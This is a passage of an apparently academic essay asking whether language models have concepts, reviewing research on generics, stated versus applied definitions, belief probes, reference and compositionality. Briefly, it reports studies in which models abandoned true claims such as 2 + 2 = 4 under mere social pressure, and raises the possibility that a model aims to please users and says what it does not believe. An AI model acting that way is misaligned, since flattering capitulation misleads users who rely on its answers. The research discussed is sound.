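The models combined the two factors in the same direction as people, though less clearly, and the larger models came close to the human pattern. This supports the better version of the statistical view, on which having a concept means knowing what is common among its instances and uncommon elsewhere. The models seem to have learned both. In Abassy and colleagues' study, the models' average ratings of how common properties are correlated with people's ratings at about 0.8 or higher. But people's ratings may be wrong, and the statistical view requires knowledge of the animals themselves.

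There is also some evidence that the information affects the models' answers. In six smaller models, the researchers shifted the internal activity in the direction associated with a factor, such as how common the property is, and the judgements changed as predicted. This partly answers the worry about the library.

The two factors explained 55% of the variation in people's ratings of the feature-describing generics, but only 3% to 42% of the variation in individual models' ratings. Part of the remaining variation depended on whether a property is characteristic of the kind. Most larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, although most Canadians are. This resembles Prasada and Dillingham's distinction between principled and merely statistical connections. However, an earlier study that Abassy and colleagues cite found that models largely failed to draw this distinction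 once the researchers controlled for how common the properties were, so whether models can draw it remains an open question.

The most important factor was whether a model rated the statement as factually accurate. This explains little, because judging whether "lions are male" is accurate already requires knowing how generics work.

The models departed in one respect from Leslie's account of people, which holds that we readily generalise about dangerous or otherwise striking properties. The models rated such properties as striking, but this had little effect on which generics they accepted. The difference from people may be small, since more recent work suggests that danger affects people's judgements only when the property is neither very rare nor very common.

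Understanding "birds fly" as a generic also requires knowing how to handle exceptions. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out some of the inferences involved. If birds fly and Tweety is a bird, we can conclude that Tweety flies, and learning that Tweety is a sparrow shouldn't change our minds. If ostriches don't fly, we should still expect other birds to. According to the studies that Abassy and colleagues review, models often handle exceptions much as people do, but may change their answers when given irrelevant or even supporting examples. Models also tend to turn generics into claims about every member of a kind, as do people, who often agree that all ducks lay eggs.

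### Stating a definition and applying it

So far, the models have done best at knowing what things are usually like, which is the knowledge the statistical view emphasizes. Some concepts also have definitions, and a model can state a definition correctly and then misapply it.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94% of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples, to produce an example that met certain conditions, and to edit something so that it did or didn't fall under the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that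 didn't follow it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

The models got about 28% of the classifications wrong, and 40% of both the production and the editing tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues report 55% for classification because they double the error rate so that guessing scores 100%. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a blog post, calls this scale misleading. It halves all three figures, although the paper doubled only the classification figure.

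Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no human would combine right and wrong answers in this way. They think a person who can define a haiku can normally recognise one. The blog post replies that students often memorise definitions they can't use, and objects that no people took the same test. Some of the adults who called 798 odd, for example, could state the full definition of an odd number. The gap between stating a definition and applying it may well be larger in the models than in people, but without a human comparison we can't tell how much larger.

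The seven models are old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran a related test on ten models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They had each model produce something, such as an example of a concept, and then asked the same model whether it fitted. Across 491 concepts, the models scored an average of 0.89 for single examples and 0.60 for lists of examples, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no judgement, these scores correspond to about 95% and 80% agreement. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 described a line on a football pitch, listed its attributes, and then answered that the line did not have all of them.

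This test measures agreement rather than accuracy, since a model can make a mistake and then approve it. The more consistent models tended to repeat more of the medical errors that doctors had identified in a separate set of cases. Consistency is still relevant to concepts, because if a model uses one standard to produce rhymes and another to judge them, it is hard to say which set of features belongs to its concept RHYME.

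The gap between stating knowledge and applying it also varies with the task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model correctly identified what characters in short stories knew or believed 99% of the time, but correctly answered only 28% of the questions that required it to use this information, for instance to predict what a character would do. On another set of stories the gaps were under nine percentage points, and on a third, one model did better at applying than at stating.

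A definition may be hard to apply partly because the word is new. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, gave models 500 pairs of problems about family relationships. One version used familiar words, and the other used invented words with explicit definitions. For example, a problem might say that "zib" means "is the mother of" and use "zib" from then on. The logic was the same in both versions, but the models did better with the familiar words:

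| Model | Advantage of familiar words, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 5.4 |

Changing the instructions or the amount of reasoning the models could do often made the difference much smaller. A model's mistakes with "zib" therefore don't prove that it lacked the concept MOTHER. But the result also calls for caution about the higher scores, because a familiar word like "moon" has many associations, and a test that uses only familiar words can't measure how much a model's success depends on those associations.

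## Whether a language model has concepts, on each view

A current language model can list typical features of birds, such as flying, having feathers and laying eggs, and its estimates of how common such features are tend to agree with people's. If this counts as knowledge, the model has most of what the statistical view requires for having the concept BIRD. But knowing that birds fly requires believing it, so a defender of the view first has to decide whether a model believes anything. Other views also require a connection with birds themselves, or an ability to combine BIRD with other concepts. Some philosophers would look for the concept inside the network.

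### Does it believe that birds fly?

An encyclopedia contains the statement that birds fly, but it has no beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether a language model has internal states that represent the world, and whether it is disposed to act on them, to determine whether it has beliefs.

Five conditions on representation come from different philosophical theories. To represent birds, a state of the model should carry information about birds, help cause what the model does, and play a part in recognisable reasoning. Its relations to other states should mirror relations in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. It should also exist because some process selected it for being useful, which for a model would be training.

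Their main example is a small model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers then trained a probe, a much simpler program that predicts some fact from a model's internal activity. The probe identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. In principle, the probe could have computed the board itself from traces of the moves, so the researchers altered the model's activity to match a different board. The model's predictions changed accordingly, which suggests that it had been using the information about the board.

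Othello has a few fixed rules, unlike the category of birds. Later work also suggests that the Othello model relied on many rules of thumb, some of which conflicted. But models trained on ordinary text provide similar evidence. In one of them, Llama 2, researchers found activity that encodes roughly where cities and landmarks are in the world. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models do represent things.

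Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about action. Programs that use a language model to write software can divide a task into steps, test the results and change the plan when a step fails, and it is natural to say that such a program believes there is a bug in the code. But the user sets the program's goals, and it often starts each session with no memory of the last. They worry most about instability, because a small change in the wording of a question can produce a very different answer. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate believer, or perhaps the model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe. They leave open whether language models have beliefs.

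*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes four tests Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for calling a model's internal state a belief. The state should usually match the truth (accuracy), and it shouldn't represent "birds fly" and "birds don't fly" as both true (coherence). The same method of reading it should work across topics, such as birds and bridges (uniformity). The model should also rely on it when answering (use).

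Coherence depends on which layer of the network is examined. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". In a model with 32 layers, the probes could separate true sentences from false ones almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. But from the fourth to the tenth layer, the same probes got negated sentences backwards, classifying "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. In the middle layers, they got both kinds right. The early layers perhaps register only that Paris is associated with France and not with Australia, and such an association isn't a belief.

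The probes also did worse when the truth of a sentence depended on several steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple sentences also worked for sentences joined by "and", and somewhat less well for "or". These limits hardly affect a simple sentence like "Birds fly", but they make it doubtful that a model has a single way of taking things to be true.

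A state can pass the other tests and still fail the test of use. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six models trained only to predict text with versions trained further to be helpful. In every model, probes could read almost perfectly whether negated statements were true, but several of the text-prediction models didn't use this information in their answers. The further training corrected this. On another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, further training made the answers worse on average, although probes could still tell the texts apart. So finding that a network encodes the fact that birds fly doesn't prove that its answers depend on that fact.

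Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, look for belief in what models do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, or whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf. They asked 16 questions about each case. Some questions were about how likely something was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to take a bet. If a model has a degree of belief z, that one number should predict all 16 answers. Leaving out a term for any general leaning towards betting, their formula for a bet amounts to this:

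odds of accepting = (odds of z / odds of the break-even probability)^β

The exponent β measures how closely the model's choices follow its belief. Suppose a model stands to gain four points if an unfamiliar bird can fly and to lose one if it can't. The bet breaks even at a probability of 20%, where the odds are 1 to 4. With two invented values of β, the formula gives:

| Degree of belief that the bird can fly | Chance of accepting, β = 3 | Chance of accepting, β = 0.5 |
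|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 40% |
| 50% | 98% | 67% |
| 90% | over 99% | 86% |

Anyone who knew the model's belief could predict its choice with the higher value, but only poorly with the lower one.

Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for weak ones. When the researchers described a choice as a bet, weak models often accepted only better odds. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

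These results also help with the worry about instability. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the models' probabilities depended on the reasoning that preceded them. Some of the instability may therefore come from a model reaching different conclusions from different trains of thought, as a person might.

Sceptics can point to how easily models abandon basic claims. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, found conversations in which models withdrew the claims that the earth is round or that 2 + 2 = 4. The user offered no evidence, only appeals to friendship or general doubts about knowledge. Some newer models held out longer. Withdrawing such claims without evidence is odd behaviour for a believer, but the researchers were looking for weak points, and the results don't show how often models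 do this in ordinary use. Losing a belief also doesn't mean losing a concept, since someone persuaded by a clever argument that birds might not be real is still thinking about birds.

A model may also say things because it is playing a part. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) mentions a study by Slocum and colleagues, who trained models on false claims. These claims could behave much like real knowledge, but those that contradicted basic facts about the world stayed brittle. Davidson would have expected this, because a model trained to say that no bird can fly would presumably still have many connected claims about wings, nests and migration.

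Someone who believes that birds fly must also be able to keep that belief after learning that penguins don't. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024), researchers told models that penguins don't fly and then asked whether "Birds fly" is accurate. With reminders like this, the models agreed with such statements much less often. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested 28 older models on problems such as whether it is reasonable to infer that Tweety flies if birds fly and Tweety is a bird. They were right 81% of the time on average, but only 25% of the time when asked whether the conclusion follows deductively, which it doesn't. Either they took "birds fly" to mean that all birds do, or they had trouble with the word "deductively".

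On a view like Davidson's, a capable current model probably believes that birds fly. It says many true things about birds, and its answers on other subjects fit together well enough that a single number can predict them. Goldstein and Levinstein count Davidson among the philosophers who think having beliefs consists in this. Philosophers who also require an internal state that steadily guides action can reasonably wait for more evidence. The statistical view requires knowledge, which requires belief, so on that view it is also uncertain whether the model has the concept of a bird.

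### Birds, or the word "bird"?

On Fodor's view, a model could have the concept BIRD without believing that birds fly. It would need a symbol that depends lawfully on birds. But a model trained only on text has had no direct contact with birds, and its internal states respond to words.

If everyone started using the word "bird" for bats tomorrow, the model's internal state would still respond to the word. But if the model stopped responding to the word, birds could not affect the state. So the connection with birds seems to depend on the connection with the word, and by Fodor's test the state means the word "bird".

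This argument assumes that only one word activates the state. Goldstein and Levinstein describe research on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the same core features were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. If the English word "bird" stopped activating the state, the French "oiseau" would still do so. Our thoughts about dogs likewise don't depend on any single sight or sound. A sceptic could say that such a state means "talk of birds", in any language. That is harder to maintain for the many models that also accept images, because a photograph of a bird is not talk. If such a model called a bat in a blurred photograph a bird, it would seem to have made the same sort of mistake as the driver who mistook a fox for a dog.

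Goldstein and Levinstein think that even a model trained only on text may be connected well enough to the world, because birds cause people to write about birds, and that writing shapes the model's states. They also discuss Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's imagined octopus, which taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. When one islander describes a new catapult, Bender and Koller think the octopus can't know what the message is about. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about the octopus, but they suggest that a clever enough listener could form hypotheses about whatever produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

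An atomist should be able to accept that a language model has concepts of things it can't see. A physicist can't see protons, but her theory connects her symbol PROTON with them. In the same way, a model's statistical knowledge of birds could connect its symbol with birds. That knowledge would be a means of having the concept, not the concept itself.

Perhaps a model doesn't need to connect its words to things itself. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that its words refer to things because of the history of those words. Suppose all Lucy knows about Peano is a claim from an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel actually proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim, she still says something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Similarly, a model's word "bird" would refer to birds because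 the model got it from people who use it for them. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner add that models might acquire concepts that match ours in this way, since they adjust their use of words to fit human usage, much as non-experts defer to experts.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reply that deferring requires an intention. Kripke's aardvark owner wasn't talking about the emperor, because he didn't intend to use "Napoleon" as others had. Lucy does have such an intention, even if she couldn't put it into words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think intentions also settle what ambiguous words mean. If someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. On their view, a language model intends neither, so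 nothing determines which one its sentence is about. They add that millions of people share the name "Muhammad", but a model has just one numerical code for it.

The point about codes is true only of a model's first step. Millière and Buckner explain that a model starts with the same numbers for a word wherever it occurs, then adjusts them layer by layer to fit the context. By the later layers, "bat" in a sentence about caves has different numbers from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. The model then has something that distinguishes the two meanings, though Hattiangadi and Schoubye could fairly say that it isn't yet an intention.

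Other philosophers doubt that borrowing a word's reference requires an intention. Millière and Buckner report Koch's argument that a model's design takes the place of an intention, since developers build the model to continue past patterns of use. Pepp thinks mechanical repetition is enough, as when small children repeat names. But if repetition is enough, it is hard to see why a photocopier doesn't refer to birds when it copies a page about them. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes a related objection, that explaining reference only by a word's historical link to an object makes reference seem too thin.

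Mollo and Millière offer a way to exclude the photocopier. When developers train a model on people's preferences, they reward it partly for getting facts right. Internal states that help it do so persist because they track the world, and nothing comparable happens in a photocopier. On this account, the later stages of training matter more than whether the model receives visual input.

Inherited reference wouldn't settle whether a model has the concept BIRD. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, someone who doesn't know French could read French sentences aloud. Her words might mean something, but she wouldn't be thinking the thoughts they express. If having a concept is being able to think thoughts that contain it, a model also needs states of its own that are about birds and can combine into thoughts.

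### New thoughts from known parts

In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either can't explain the systematicity of thought or explain it only by imitating a system of symbols and rules. Researchers have tried to test the first possibility. A chatbot's ability to write new sentences proves little by itself, because its training data may include similar ones. So researchers train networks on small artificial languages and hold back some combinations for testing.

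Millière and Buckner distinguish results on familiar words in new roles from results on new sentence structures. Networks nearly always succeed when a word that appeared only as a subject in training appears as an object. But in a 2022 study, standard networks failed almost completely when the sentence structure itself was new, for instance when phrases were nested more deeply than in training. A later study traced part of this failure to accidental patterns in the test, and networks did much better once the researchers removed them.

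In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on many small invented languages, and for each one it had to work out new rules from a few examples. It became as accurate as people and made similar mistakes. But critics reported, most recently in 2025, that it failed on trivial variations and couldn't repeat an action more times than it had in training. These failures suggest the network hadn't learned a fully general rule, though people's abilities have limits too.

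Another 2025 study looked at how networks combine things. It trained a network to follow chains of assignments, such as a = 7, b = a, c = b, and give the value of c. The network first used shortcuts that depended on the particular contents, and later developed a general procedure that worked for any letters and numbers. Fodor thought networks lacked this sort of process. The result doesn't show that chatbots always reason this way. Millière and Buckner also cite evidence that language models have a general mechanism for simple logical arguments, which the models' knowledge of the world can override.

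Asking a model for a typical pet fish would reveal little about how it combines concepts, because people often write about pet goldfish. The model could retrieve a description of pet fish without combining PET and FISH, as Prinz thinks people often do.

Some of the problems in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* come closer to a test. In one, a model must judge whether it can reasonably infer from "birds fly" that white birds fly. In another, it is told that Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not, and must recognize that it can't tell whether Republican Quakers are pacifists. Claude 3 Opus was right 96.5% of the time across 15 types of problem, including these two. The researchers also used made-up kinds, such as "zarpies", that a model could not have read about, and the pattern of answers was nearly the same (a correlation of 0.95).

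These problems test a model's guesses about what combinations are like, but Fodor argued that one can think about pet fish without making such guesses. On his view, a model must take a pet fish to be a pet and a fish, but it need not expect to find one in a bowl. Current models can clearly use familiar concepts in new combinations. It is less clear that this ability is guaranteed, as it would be if they worked by Fodor's rules. If having concepts requires that guarantee, it is also unclear whether people qualify, since Hampton's volunteers sorted sports and games inconsistently.

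### Features, neurons and special-purpose systems

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) identify three tiers of understanding inside a network. At the first tier, the model forms what researchers call features, which are directions in the space of its possible patterns of activity. At the second, it learns facts that connect features. At the third, it learns a principle that explains many facts at once.

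Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the bridge's name, descriptions and pictures of the bridge, and text about it in several languages. It was most active for that particular bridge, so it wasn't a feature for bridges in general. When the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge even where it was irrelevant, for example by naming it as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

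Beckmann and Queloz think such features function much like human concepts, since each groups many appearances of a thing. If so, BIRD would belong to the first tier, and the fact that birds fly would belong to the second, because it connects one feature with another. A model could then have the concept without having learned that birds fly. This puts Beckmann and Queloz closer to Fodor than to the statistical view, even though a network forms its features by picking up statistical patterns. They don't claim that networks understand things as we do, and they warn that the methods for finding features sometimes split one feature in two or pick up statistical accidents.

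It is also unclear where in a network to look for a concept. If features are directions, the pattern for birds may be spread over many neurons. But Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers found individual neurons in Llama 2 that reliably encode where a place is or when an event happened. A similar neuron for birds would be easier to recognise as a symbol than a distributed pattern. Even if that neuron responded only to birds, though, it could stand for birds, for talk of birds, or for flying animals with feathers, so finding it would not settle what it represents.

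The philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks people use concepts to draw on special-purpose systems, such as those for movement, space and feeling. For example, someone can judge whether a penguin would fit in a bicycle basket by picturing the attempt. A commentator doubted that language models can draw on such systems, and Shea agrees in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface* that they seem to lack many of them. He adds that a model that has learned how similar colours are to one another may have something like such a system. The rough map inside Llama 2 might be another example, if the model can use it to work out routes and not just to store locations.

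Shea leaves open whether language models have concepts, because he treats "concept" as a theoretical term that can be defined broadly or narrowly. If a concept is just a representation that a system can freely combine with others, then children, some animals and some computers may have concepts. If having concepts also requires working memory, control of attention and a place where special-purpose systems come together, current models probably don't have them. He prefers to say which abilities a system has and what they explain. That is sensible for psychology, but the dispute about BIRD is about more than the word "concept", because the rival views also disagree about what makes a free-floating symbol a symbol for birds.

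### A proof about primes

A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that divides evenly only by 1 and itself. Because this definition is agreed, it is easier to tell when a model is wrong about what a prime is than when it is wrong about what a bird is, since birds have no agreed definition.

Millière and Buckner report that language models have become good at advanced competition problems that require valid step-by-step proofs. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed, would be much harder. Suppose a model proved it and a computer verified every step. How strong would the evidence be that the model has the concept PRIME?

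The hypothesis is about a function that we can write in two ways when s is greater than 1:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + … = the product, over all primes p, of 1/(1 − 1/p^s)

Each factor on the right equals 1 + 1/p^s + 1/p^(2s) + …. When we multiply all these sums together, we get 1/n^s exactly once for every whole number n, because each n is a product of primes in only one way. For example, 1/12^s comes from multiplying 1/2^(2s) by 1/3^s.

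Euler's product formula holds only if the product includes exactly the numbers that fit the definition of a prime, so someone who knew only what primes are typically like would get it wrong. Oddness is a very reliable feature of primes, since 24 of the 25 primes below 100 are odd, but 26 of the 50 odd numbers below 100 aren't prime. If we include 9 because it looks typical, 1/9^s appears twice, once from 9 and once from 3 times 3. If we leave out 2 because it is the only even prime, the terms for all the even numbers are missing.

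So such a proof would be evidence that a model can use a concept by its definition, which some educated adults fail to do with odd numbers. It wouldn't be evidence for the statistical view, and would best support an account like Peacocke's, since a long correct proof takes many correct inferences. But much of the proof might not require the concept PRIME, because one can state the hypothesis in terms of the function without mentioning primes. A model with less reliable habits could also reach the same proof by trying again whenever a proof checker rejected a step. A mathematician could do that too, though, and we wouldn't say that she lacked the concept.

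The atomist's worry about text also disappears with the concept of a prime. Primes don't cause anything, so no mathematician has had the contact with them that people have with birds. If Fodor's account allows a theory to connect a mathematician's symbol with primes, it is hard to see why a theory shouldn't be enough for a language model too.

The proof would be strongest as evidence that the model can combine concepts. If the argument was new, the model couldn't have found all of it in its training text and would have had to combine familiar mathematical concepts in new ways over a very long stretch of reasoning. The proof by itself wouldn't show what happened inside the network, although one would expect something like Beckmann and Queloz's third tier, where a model grasps principles. Mathematics may also be the subject in which Shea's special-purpose systems matter least.

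Success with PRIME wouldn't show that a model has BIRD, because BIRD has no definition to reason from and contact with the world may matter more. The table shows what each view implies about whether a model has BIRD, and what a proof of this kind would add about PRIME.

| View | What having BIRD requires | Does a capable current model have it? | What such a proof would support about PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
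| Statistical | Knowing which features birds reliably have | Largely, if it has beliefs at all | Nothing, since typical features aren't enough |
| Belief-based, judged by behaviour | Many connected beliefs about birds, most of them true | Probably | Strong support |
| Belief-based, judged by internal states | A state that tracks the truth and steadily guides action | Open | Some support, but no direct evidence about the states |
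| Atomism | A symbol that depends on birds in the right way | Plausible for models that take pictures, disputed for text alone | A model is no worse placed than a mathematician |
| Combination, as a further demand | Using BIRD freely in new thoughts | Yes in practice, but without Fodor's guarantee | Strong support |
| Beckmann and Queloz | A feature that unifies the many appearances of birds | Probably, judging by similar features | Suggests a grasp of principles, without showing the mechanism |
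| Shea, narrow definition | A representation that combines freely | Probably | Strong support |
| Shea, broad definition | Links to special-purpose systems, memory and control of attention | Probably not yet | Little either way |
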